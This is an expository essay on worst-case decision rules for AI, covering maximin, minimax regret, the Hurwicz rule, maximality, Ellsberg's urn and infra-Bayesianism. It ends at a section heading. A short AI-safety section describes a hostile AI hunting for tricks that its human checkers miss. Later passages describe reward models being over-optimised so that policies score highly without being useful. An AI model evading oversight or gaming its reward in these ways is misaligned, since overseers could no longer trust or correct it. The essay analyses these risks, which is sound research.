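# Worst-case decision rules for AI: maximin, minimax regret and infra-Bayesianism

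## Worst-case rules and how they differ

An agent that follows a worst-case decision rule judges each plan by how badly it could turn out in the circumstances the agent considers possible, and chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad. The more usual approach in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence assigns a probability to every circumstance and chooses the plan with the best average result. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought worst-case rules into statistics around 1940, and they spread from there to economics, engineering and philosophy. They interest AI researchers because an AI system may be unsure which world it is in, and may have no good grounds for the probabilities that an average requires. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, grew out of that interest. Its agent judges each hypothesis by its worst case, but still uses a prior (an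 ordinary assignment of probabilities) to weigh the hypotheses against each other.

People use "worst case" loosely for several rules, which can lead to different choices even between two bets. We therefore need to define the rules before arguing about whether to build one into a machine.

### Utilities, worlds and policies

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Let W be the set of possible worlds, each a full description of everything that matters to the decision. A policy π specifies an action for every history of observations the agent might have. U(π, w) is the utility the agent gets by following π in world w. The agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of each policy it could adopt, which could be a table, a simulator or a neural network.

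If the world model supplies a probability P(w) for every world, each policy has an expected utility, which is its average utility weighted by those probabilities:

E_P[U(π)] = Σ P(w) · U(π, w), summed over all worlds w in W.

An expected-utility maximiser adopts the policy for which this number is highest.

The rules below rank whole policies rather than single actions, which can change what an agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which an agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a single toss of a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails; bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Judged separately by its worst case, each bet is worse than refusing, because it could lose 10. But accepting both bets gains 5 however the coin lands. An agent that looks for the best worst case among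 complete plans will therefore accept both, while one that applies the same test to each bet as it arrives will refuse both.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be represented by numerical probabilities, from "unmeasurable" uncertainty, which cannot. Here, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. For a long time it was unclear whether the distinction mattered in practice, because Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage had shown how to infer probabilities from a person's choices. Someone who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another treats the first as more likely, and if all the person's choices satisfy certain postulates, they determine exact probabilities. On this view, even a one-off event with no statistics has a probability for anyone willing to bet on it sensibly,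 so almost nothing is left in Knight's category.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for choices that many reasonable people make but that violate Savage's postulates. The best-known case uses an urn with ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays 1 or 0 depending on the colour of a single marble drawn from the urn.

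| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people choose bet I over bet II, and many of them also choose bet IV over bet III. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

No probability distribution fits this pair of choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers I to II must have r > b. If the same person prefers IV to III, then b + y > r + y, so b > r. The contradiction doesn't depend on the size of the prize or the person's taste for risk, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

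The violated postulate is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two actions should not depend on their outcomes in circumstances where those outcomes are the same. Bets I and II both pay 0 on yellow, and changing that 0 to 1 in both turns them into bets III and IV.

People dispute what the urn experiment shows. The choices are common but not universal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experiments that found the pattern less often than its reputation suggests. It also reports a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet has probably arranged the odds. Ellsberg mentions a blunter response from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people who choose this way need more practice with the axioms. None of this changes the algebra, which shows that someone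 who chooses I and IV is not acting on any single distribution. Ellsberg insisted that the behaviour is still deliberate and orderly, but the experiment alone doesn't settle whether it is also rational.

A credal set represents the state of mind of such a person rather well. It is a closed, convex set C of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. "Convex" means that whenever two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. For the urn, C contains every distribution that gives red exactly 1/3, gives blue some b between 0 and 2/3, and gives yellow the remainder. The lower expectation of a policy is the smallest expected utility that any member of the set gives it, and the upper expectation is the largest:

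L(π) = min of E_P[U(π)] over all P in C

H(π) = max of E_P[U(π)] over all P in C

The last column of the table lists the lower expectations of the four bets. An agent that ranks bets by this column prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects tend to do.

Credal sets also distinguish between evidence that a coin is fair and a lack of evidence about its bias. Suppose one coin has landed heads about fifty times in a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed and nothing is known about its bias. A single distribution gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, whereas the credal set is {1/2} for the first and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second. With single distributions, the difference does show up later, because the next few tosses will shift the second estimate much more than the first, but this gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin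 today.

### Maximin

Wald's maximin rule, in its plainest form, uses no probabilities at all. It selects the policy with the best worst outcome:

choose π to maximise the minimum of U(π, w) over all w in W.

The older literature calls that minimum the "security level". Some authors work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. The same rule is then called minimax, and it selects the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

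In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich describes the rule as a game in which the decision maker moves first and Nature then chooses the state that is worst for that decision. The order of moves is part of the definition. Because Nature responds to the policy the agent has adopted, different policies may have different worst cases, and there need not be an equilibrium in which each side's move is the best response to the other's. The opponent is only a metaphor for taking the minimum over possible states.

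With a credal set in hand, the same idea applies to expected values. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation:

choose π to maximise L(π).

Economists call this version maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Γ-maximin. In this report, maximin refers to this version. Wald's plain form is the special case in which C contains every distribution over W, because the worst of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst world.

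How much the agent knows about the probabilities makes a large difference. In an example with two slot machines, the safe arm S pays 0.45 units of utility for certain, while the risky arm R pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The lower expectation of S is 0.45, and that of R is 0.40, reached when p = 0.4. Maximin therefore picks S, by a margin of 0.05.

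If the agent then learns that p is at least 0.6, the lower expectation of R rises to 0.60 and maximin switches to R. The plain form of the rule, applied to the two worlds "R pays" and "R does not pay", would still choose S, even if p were 0.99, because R might pay nothing. Much of the ridicule of worst-case reasoning is aimed at this plain form, which gives full weight to any disaster that is barely possible. An agent that uses a credal set can give a remote disaster little weight, provided that every distribution in the set assigns it a low probability.

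Wald's own framework was closer to the second version than the textbook summary suggests. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) treats the unknown as a probability distribution. The experimenter knows a class of distributions that contains the true one, and compares procedures by their risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the experiment. The worst case is then the highest *expected* loss under any distribution in the class.

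### The axioms behind maximin

For about four decades the main argument for maximin was that it seemed reasonable when no prior was available. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave it a foundation of the kind that Savage had given to expected utility. They began with an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns to each state of the world a lottery over outcomes, and asked which conditions on those preferences make the agent a maximin agent. There are six:

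1. Weak order. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence. If the agent prefers f to g, it still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an act whose payoff is the same in every state; and the converse holds too.
3. Continuity. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
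4. Monotonicity. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
5. Uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, then it likes any mixture of the two at least as much as it likes f.
6. Non-degeneracy. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty credal set C such that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if

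min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and the sixth condition makes C unique as well.

Expected utility theory shares most of the conditions on this list. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which has the same role in their framework as the sure-thing principle has in Savage's. Standard independence requires the preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act, whereas certainty-independence requires this only when the third act is constant.

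Ellsberg's urn shows why the restriction is needed. A maximin agent is indifferent between a bet on blue and a bet on yellow, since either might have no chance of winning. Mixing each bet half and half with the bet on yellow leaves the yellow bet unchanged, with a lower expectation of 0, but turns the blue bet into an even chance of holding either bet. Because blue and yellow together have probability 2/3, this blue-yellow mixture wins with probability exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Standard independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the two results, but a maximin agent prefers the blue-yellow mixture because the yellow bet hedges the blue one. A constant payoff can't act as a hedge, so mixing two bets with the same constant doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The fifth condition requires the agent to favor hedging when it makes a difference.

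The proof also constructs the credal set C, which none of the six conditions mentions. Every act has a certainty equivalent, a constant payoff that the agent likes exactly as much. For each act, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its certainty equivalent and every other act's expected utility is at least as high as that other act's certainty equivalent. They use a separation theorem, a result about placing a flat boundary between two convex sets that do not overlap. These distributions, together with their mixtures and limits, make up C.

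So C summarizes an agent's choices and may not reflect its evidence. A small C may belong to an agent that knows a great deal or to one that is merely bold. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations. In one, C extends the Bayesian's single prior to a set of priors. In the other, C is the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, and the theorem justifies Wald's criterion. The second reading is more natural for an AI designer who has to write the set down, but the axioms do not specify what to put in it.

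### Regret, optimism and incomplete rankings

Savage proposed a different use of the worst case in 1951. The regret of a policy in a given world is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that world. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. For a credal set, each distribution takes the place of a world:

regret(π, P) = max of E_P[U(π′)] over all available π′, minus E_P[U(π)]

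choose π to minimise the maximum of regret(π, P) over all P in C.

Between the two arms this reverses the verdict of maximin. The agent regrets S most if p turns out to be 0.9, when R would have brought 0.90 in place of 0.45, a shortfall of 0.45. It regrets R most if p is 0.4, when S would have brought 0.45 in place of 0.40, a shortfall of 0.05. Minimax regret picks R, and by a wide margin. Maximin looks only at p = 0.4, where the difference between the arms happens to be small, while minimax regret also counts what the agent gives up if things go well. (Learning theorists use the word "regret" for something else, the reward that a learner loses over time compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. That quantity is learning regret.)

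The older literature can mislead because "loss" there sometimes already means regret. Wald calls a decision correct when its loss is zero. In his example, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot, and one of the two decisions has zero loss at every possible proportion of defective items. Loss of this kind measures how far a decision falls short of the best one, so minimising the maximum loss is the same as minimising the maximum regret if the costs of experimenting are set aside. The two rules differ when utilities are on a fixed scale, as with the two arms.

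Leonid Hurwicz's proposal, also from 1951, was to look at the best case as well as the worst. The Hurwicz rule ranks policies by a fixed weighted average of the two, where t is the weight on the worst case:

choose π to maximise t · L(π) + (1 − t) · H(π).

Setting t = 1 gives maximin and t = 0 gives pure optimism. Arm S scores 0.45 at any t. Arm R scores 0.4t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.9 − 0.5t, which exceeds 0.45 whenever t is below 0.9, so only a very pessimistic agent chooses the safe arm. The difficulty is deciding how to set t. Iskandar's *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) is about deciding whether further medical research is worth its cost. Iskandar treats the weight as an attitude to ambiguity that the context of the decision must justify, and asks analysts to fix their rule before they see the results.

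Hurwicz also investigated which principles would lead someone to consider only an option's best and worst payoffs. The post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of the result. Besides transitivity and a weak form of dominance, it assumes two principles that seem reasonable for an agent with no evidence. The first is that it doesn't matter which world has which payoff. The second is that two worlds can be counted as one when neither option distinguishes between them. For example, two options might have payoffs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) across three worlds. Neither option distinguishes between the first two worlds, so merging them leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good because they differ only in labels. But (1, 1, 0) is also a relabelling of (0, 1, 1), so the agent must be indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1,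 1). This is hard to accept, because the second is better in the middle world and worse in none. The argument requires complete ignorance, though. An agent that knows a third of the marbles are red has no reason to treat red and blue as interchangeable labels, so the result does not apply to it.

All three rules put every policy somewhere on a scale. Maximality declines to do so. It excludes a policy only when some single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set:

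π is permitted if no available π′ has E_P[U(π′)] > E_P[U(π)] for all P in C.

S is better than R when p is below 0.45 and worse when p is above it, so maximality permits both. If the agent were merely indifferent between them, adding 0.01 to S's payoff would settle the choice. Under maximality, however, R stays permitted until S's payoff is above 0.9, and S stays permitted until its payoff is below 0.4. Many philosophers of imprecise probability think this is the honest response to the evidence, but a machine has to act, and Iskandar points out that rules of this type need a further convention for selecting one policy before they yield a single value.

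These rules also differ over Ellsberg's urn. The Hurwicz rule agrees with the common choices whenever t is above one half: bet II then scores (1 − t) · 2/3, which is less than bet I's 1/3, and IV beats III for the same values of t. Maximality permits every choice, including the common ones. Minimax regret cannot produce the common choices, because it ranks the bets in each pair equally. If b is the probability of blue, bet I has its greatest regret at b = 2/3 and bet II at b = 0, and both regrets are 1/3. III and IV tie in the same way. Ellsberg gives the general reason in a note. Where two actions pay the same, both have zero regret, so the size of the shared payment doesn't affect the choice, and someone who decides by regret never violates the sure-thing principle. They instead violate the postulate that requires a complete ordering of actions.

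### Adding an option, and tossing a coin

Adding a third arm, T, shows how regret changes the ordering. T does well when R does badly. It yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if p is 0.4, and that probability falls linearly to zero as p rises to 0.9. The agent must still pull one arm.

Adding T raises the benchmark at p = 0.4, the payoff of the best available arm, from 0.45 to 0.90. This raises the largest regret of R from 0.05 to 0.50. The largest regret of S remains 0.45, and that of T is 0.90, at p = 0.9. Minimax regret now picks S, so the agent has switched from preferring R to preferring S because of an arm that it does not pull. This happens because the first maximum in the regret formula runs over every option on the menu. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule score each policy by its own payoffs, so adding T does not change how they rank S and R.

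| Rule | Choice from S and R | Choice from S, R and T | Ellsberg's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | S | S | I and IV |
| Minimax regret | R | S | ties in both pairs |
| Hurwicz | R if t is below 0.9 | R if t is below 0.9 | I and IV if t is above 1/2 |
| Maximality | permits both | permits all three | permits every choice |

This reversal is a defect for anyone who wants a stable order of preference, and it is awkward for an AI system whose menu of options depends on what its search procedure happened to find. A defender of regret can answer that the menu carries information about what was possible, and that regret is supposed to measure how far a choice falls short of that. Kosoy's case for choosing maximin over its competitors relies instead on a way of rewriting one rule as another.

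The table assumes that the agent picks one arm, but the agent could also let a chance device pick, which can be better under a worst-case rule. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportion, so a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning. Ellsberg remarks that subjects who were free to choose their colour could flip a coin to decide it, and that this might alter their choices. It should alter the choices of maximin agents. If a fraction r of the balls is red, the coin-flipper wins with probability ½ · r + ½ · (1 − r), which is one half for every r. The coin flip therefore has a lower expectation of 1/2, while a bet on either colour alone has a lower expectation of 0.

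An agent with a single distribution can't gain by randomising, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, and an average never exceeds the larger of them. An agent with a credal set averages the two bets' expected utilities under each distribution, then takes the minimum. The distribution that is worst for one bet may be good for the other, and no single distribution is worst for both, so the minimum of the average can be higher than either bet's minimum. This requires that the contents of the urn not depend on how the coin falls. An opponent who filled the urn after seeing the coin could bring the worst-case expected utility back down to 0. The agent must also be able to randomise in practice, which is why Iskandar, writing about health policy, counts a randomised strategy only when it is explicitly on the list of options.

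Randomising does not always help. With only S and R available, p = 0.4 is a worst case for both arms, and any chance of pulling R lowers the guaranteed expected payoff, so maximin chooses S. Randomising helps slightly under minimax regret, where pulling R with probability 0.9 and S otherwise reduces the largest regret from 0.05 to 0.045.

With T available, the gain is large. Suppose the agent pulls R with probability 9/14 and T with probability 5/14. Its expected reward is 9/14 × 0.4 + 5/14 × 0.9, or about 0.579, at p = 0.4, and 9/14 × 0.9 + 0, also about 0.579, at p = 0.9. Because each arm's expected reward is linear in p, the mixture yields the same amount everywhere in between. R and T guarantee only 0.40 and 0 on their own, but the mixture guarantees more than the safe arm, S. Maximin therefore chooses the mixture over S. Minimax regret does too, because the best attainable result is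 0.9 at both ends of the range and the mixture falls short of it by 0.321 at each. Maximality, which permitted all three arms, now excludes S because the mixture beats it at every value of p.

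## The case for optimising the worst case, and the objections

People in AI safety use "worst-case thinking" for two proposals. In one, the people who build or oversee an AI system assume the worst when they judge whether their safety plan will work. In the other, the system itself ranks its policies by a worst-case value such as the lower expectation. A team could adopt either proposal without the other. For example, it could assume the worst about a system that maximises ordinary expected utility, or build a maximin agent without asking what happens if the agent's credal set is wrong.

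### Designers who assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris's post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several often-confused reasons for AI designers to consider the worst case. One is that something may be optimising against them. If ten smart people check a hostile AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will look for a trick they miss, so it can be dangerous even if only a few of its possible actions are disastrous. A different reason is that most of the possibilities may be bad. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, might usually produce misaligned models, but it does not optimise for misalignment. If half the models it could find were safe, the developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

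Other reasons for considering the worst case concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still study the scenarios that are worse than expected, if extra work would change the odds most there. A project may also have a hundred strange ways to fail that are worth removing even though each is improbable.

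The objection that a scenario is far-fetched should therefore get a different answer in each case. When there is an adversary, the answer is that the action is strange, but something is searching for it. When the claim is that most possibilities are bad, the two sides should argue about the actual distribution of possibilities. The cryptographer can agree that the scenario is far-fetched and carry on. Mary Phuong, who helped with the post, proposes reducing the list to two questions, which are when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus on the worlds where they do.

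Little of this carries over to an AI's own objective, so a worst-case objective for the machine needs separate arguments. If most outcomes are bad, an agent with accurate probabilities already takes that into account, and maximising the average is good enough. Researchers may have good reason to study a problem, but that doesn't mean the finished machine should act as though the problem were certain to arise. Adversaries do matter, because an opponent who observes the agent's policy and responds to it may really try to bring about the worst case. But much of an agent's uncertainty is about things that do not respond to its policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to Wald's rule on these grounds in 1951, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes, saying that Nature, unlike an opponent in a game, has no interest in reducing your winnings.

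### A guarantee in every world

The most direct argument is that a maximin value is a guarantee. Let P* be the distribution that really determines how the agent's policies turn out. If P* belongs to the credal set C, then

E_P*[U(π)] ≥ L(π) for every policy π,

by the definition of the lower expectation L(π), and maximin selects the policy with the highest guarantee. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends this lower bound for safety work in particular. If the agent's models may all be somewhat wrong, or if the environment may respond to its policy, an average over hypotheses may be the wrong thing to optimise.

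The inequality is trivial, but the guarantee holds only if P* is in C, the utility function is right, and the agent finds the true minimum or a lower bound on it. Getting the utility function right is a separate problem when the goal itself is uncertain. The guarantee is also only for the expected value, so a policy with a lower expectation of 0.45 may still yield nothing in a particular case.

A bigger problem is that the inequality doesn't justify the rule. It holds for every policy, so an agent that maximises an average could also compute L(π) and report it to its overseers. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent defend the worst case in roughly this way, treating a malevolent Nature as a device for finding out how badly a decision rule could perform. Sniedovich answers that once we have these lower bounds we still have to decide which option is best, and gives a table in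 which maximin leads to a bad choice. One option yields 3 in each of ten scenarios. The other three yield anything from 0 to 900, with averages of about 450 and minimums of 0, 1 and 2. Maximin picks the first option, giving up about 447 on average to raise the minimum from 2 to 3.

The usual reply is that this cost is an insurance premium. That seems partly fair, since protection costs money. But people who buy insurance compare the premium with the cover, and maximin does not. In another of Sniedovich's examples, a facility can pay $12 million for complete protection against natural disasters, or $6 million for protection that is complete in four scenarios out of five and leaves $7 million of damage in the fifth. Minimax selects the $12 million project, which costs $6 million more in four scenarios and saves $1 million in the fifth.

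A designer can keep most of the guarantee while giving up much less average performance. In 1952, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed limiting how far a policy's worst case may fall below the best attainable worst case, then choosing the policy within that limit that has the highest average under a guessed prior. With an allowance of 1 in the ten-scenario table, this rule selects the option with a minimum of 2 and an average of 450.2. I think the guarantee argument justifies setting a minimum standard, but it justifies maximin only where gains above the minimum matter little.

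The guarantee also no longer holds if the true distribution lies outside the set. The agent that pulled the risky arm did so because it believed the probability of a reward was at least 0.6. If the real probability is 0.2, its expected reward is 0.2, not the guaranteed 0.6. Sniedovich warns against a common version of this mistake, in which an analyst checks the worst case only within a small neighbourhood of the best estimate. The analyst then has to justify the neighbourhood's centre and size.

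Machine learning engineers often represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, and use the disagreement between the models to measure that uncertainty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. If the scores are unbiased, the gap between the result of training on an ensemble of n models and the ideal result shrinks like 1/√n. But developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, so the members may share errors and "herd toward the same flawed preferences". Taking the lowest score from such an ensemble would not expose an error that every member makes.

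An agent that averages over a prior does no better here, because a prior that gives the truth no weight also fails. A defender of maximin can also widen the set until it probably contains the truth, though this creates other difficulties.

### When no prior is justified

Averaging over possible outcomes requires weights, and sometimes the evidence does not determine them. Two designers with the same evidence might then choose different priors, and their machines would act differently for no reason either designer could defend. A decision rule that doesn't use a prior seems to avoid this problem.

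The philosopher John Rawls argued this way about justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He held that, since they have no evidence about their position, they should not invent probabilities and should choose by maximin. The economist John Harsanyi rejected both steps in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975).

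In Harsanyi's best-known example, a person in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, so it requires taking the New York job however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because behaviour should not depend wholly on an unlikely event no matter how small its probability becomes. He concedes that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where expected utility would recommend almost the same thing.

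Harsanyi thought maximin did no better when applied to people instead of possible worlds. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under maximin, the doctor must give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

The job example is an objection to Wald's plain rule, and it is much weaker against maximin over a credal set. Suppose death has utility 0, the New York job 60 and the Chicago job 100. If every distribution in the set gives a crash a probability of at most one in a million, the lower expectation of the Chicago job is at least 99.9999, and maximin selects it. The New York job wins only if the set contains a crash probability above 40%. The lower expectation also changes continuously with the upper limit on that probability, so the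 continuity objection no longer applies in its original form.

The remaining, narrower objection is that a worst-case rule ignores how likely each distribution in the set is to be right, so one that the agent included only to be safe counts as much as its best guess. If someone includes a crash probability of 41% because of a rumour, the agent stays in New York.

Harsanyi also argues that no one can avoid assigning probabilities. Someone might be offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If they take the first bet, they are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and if they take the second, as at most one half. On this view, someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one, and is responsible for that estimate even if they never made it explicitly.

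This argument works for one choice between two bets but fails when a third is added. If the third is a lottery ticket with a known 45% chance of $100, an agent whose credal set puts the candidate's chance of winning anywhere from 40% to 60% prefers the ticket to both election bets, because each has a worst-case chance of 40%. By Harsanyi's method, we would have to infer that the agent thinks the candidate has less than a 45% chance of winning and less than a 45% chance of losing. No single probability fits both, as with Ellsberg's urn.

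Harsanyi could appeal to the postulates of rationality that are supposed to rule out a maximin agent. But he states only two of them in the paper, that preferences should be transitive and that a better prize at the same odds is better, and a maximin agent satisfies both. The agent violates the independence condition, which belongs with the postulates that Harsanyi describes as more technical but "equally compelling". The dispute is about whether that condition is compelling.

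An agent can act without a prior, but this alone doesn't favour maximin, because minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule and maximality don't need a prior either. Hubin (1980) argues similarly in *Minimizing maximin* that Rawls's arguments fail to show that maximin is the uniquely rational way to choose. Savage had once hoped that the minimax rule would give statisticians an almost universal way to manage without Bayes' theorem, but by 1961 he was calling the rule "an acknowledged failure".

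Maximin also leaves room for arbitrary choices, because someone has to choose the set of probabilities. With the two slot machines, the decision depends on whether the minimum value of p in the set is above or below 0.45. A cautious designer might set the minimum at 0.40 and a bolder one at 0.50, and they could justify the difference no better than a difference between two priors. A partial reply is that the designer only has to decide which side of 0.45 the minimum falls on, which is easier than specifying a whole distribution over p. But the decision then depends on the edge of the set, where there is usually the least evidence.

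### Options that look better than they are

A third argument starts from the optimiser's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Suppose an agent estimates the value of many options, with errors that are zero on average, and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option can come top because it is good or because the agent overestimated it, so the chosen option's true value tends to be lower than its estimate, even though each estimate was unbiased.

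*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reproduces a calculation from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Every option has a true value of 0, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by about 2 with thirty. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It also cites classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8.00 sold for an average of $10.01.

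An AI that searches through millions of plans should suffer more from this than an executive with three proposals. Language models already show the effect. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* notes that as N grows, the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a reward model may be accurate only on typical responses, so selecting for a high score can favour atypical ones that it misjudges. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. This works if the reduced score never exceeds the true quality and stays close to it for good responses.

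*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) comes closer to maximin by training on the lowest reward that any member of an ensemble gives to each response. This is harsher than the lower expectation L(π), which uses a single worst-case distribution for the whole policy. Here a different model can supply the minimum for each response, and an average of minimums is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

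The curse may not call for a worst-case rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is that naive estimates overstate the value of the optimiser's decisions, not that the decisions are bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, correcting for the curse lowers every estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged.

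The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets 5 fewer coins than the exact box holds. Maximin correctly picks the exact box, since the box marked 60 might hold as few as 41.

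But a Bayesian can get it right as well. Smith and Winkler recommend putting a prior on the true values, combining it with the estimates, and ranking the options by the result. This pulls noisy estimates towards the prior and leaves precise ones nearly unchanged. It also lets the agent use information that maximin discards. If boxes like these usually hold anything from zero to several hundred coins, a label of 60 is good evidence that the box holds about 60. The Bayesian therefore takes that box, while the maximin agent still takes the 50 coins.

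So the case for maximin now depends on how far we can trust the prior, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In simulations, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that Bayesian correction performs best when the prior is exactly right, and gets worse as the true effects move away from it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats errors of this type. The *AISC team report* on the same question adds the practical problems that priors are hard to specify and exact calculation may be infeasible. The actions that look best also tend to be far from those the designers have data on, so the agent relies most on its prior where nobody has checked it.

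Weak precautions may not be enough either. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they commonly penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this penalty works when large errors in the reward are rare enough. When the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

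All of this also counts against a careless worst-case agent. A lower bound is itself an estimate, and an agent that looks for the highest one will tend to find one that is too high. If each of thirty options has a lower bound with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all thirty are correct is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

The guarantee survives selection only if the true distribution is in the single set from which the agent computes every bound. If it is, the inequality above holds for all policies at once, so however many the agent searches, the chosen policy's true expected value can't fall below its lower expectation. A correct prior gives a Bayesian comparable protection against disappointment on average, but the maximin agent only needs its set to contain the true distribution, which is a weaker condition. This seems to me the best argument for having a powerful optimiser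 use worst-case values. However, it supports pessimistic estimates, which a penalty for uncertainty can supply without full maximin.

### Losses that cannot be undone

An agent that can try again can learn from its mistakes, and it should aim for a good average over many attempts. But some mistakes leave no chance to try again. If a machine destroys itself, an ecosystem or its owners' ability to correct it, neither later successes nor lessons from the mistake can make up for the loss.

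Ordinary expected utility can already take account of this. Suppose that an AI can start an untested industrial process today. If the process is safe, it yields 1 unit of utility in each of two years. If not, it causes permanent damage worth −100. The AI could also spend the first year on a test that settles the question, and run the process in the second year only if it is safe. Let q be the probability that it is unsafe:

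start now: 2(1 − q) − 100q = 2 − 102q

test first: 1 − q

Testing is better whenever q is above 1/101, or roughly 1%. An expected-utility maximiser with q = 0.03 will run the test without any worst-case rule, because its utility function includes the damage and it considers the value of information when planning.

The rules give different answers when the agent doesn't know whether the risk is above or below 1%. Suppose q could be anything from 0.001 to 0.02. An agent that estimates q at 0.005 will start now, since it expects 1.49 from starting and 0.995 from testing. The maximin agent looks at the worst case, q = 0.02, where starting is worth −0.04 and testing is worth 0.98, so it runs the test. Most people would probably agree with the maximin agent here, because testing loses about half a unit if the estimate is right and gains about one unit if the true risk is 2%.

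But this is persuasive because the stakes are so large, and maximin would be just as strict if they were much smaller. It prefers the safe slot machine to the risky one because of a possible shortfall of 0.05, which the agent could recover the next day. The rule gives no extra weight to permanent losses. A designer who is especially concerned about them could instead limit the probability of irreversible damage under every distribution in the set, and let the agent use averages for everything else.

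The argument also works only if one of the options is safe. Waiting was safe in the example because nothing happened in the meantime. An AI advising on an epidemic may face permanent losses whether it acts or waits, in which case "avoid the irreversible" does not select an option.

### When every option has a terrible worst case

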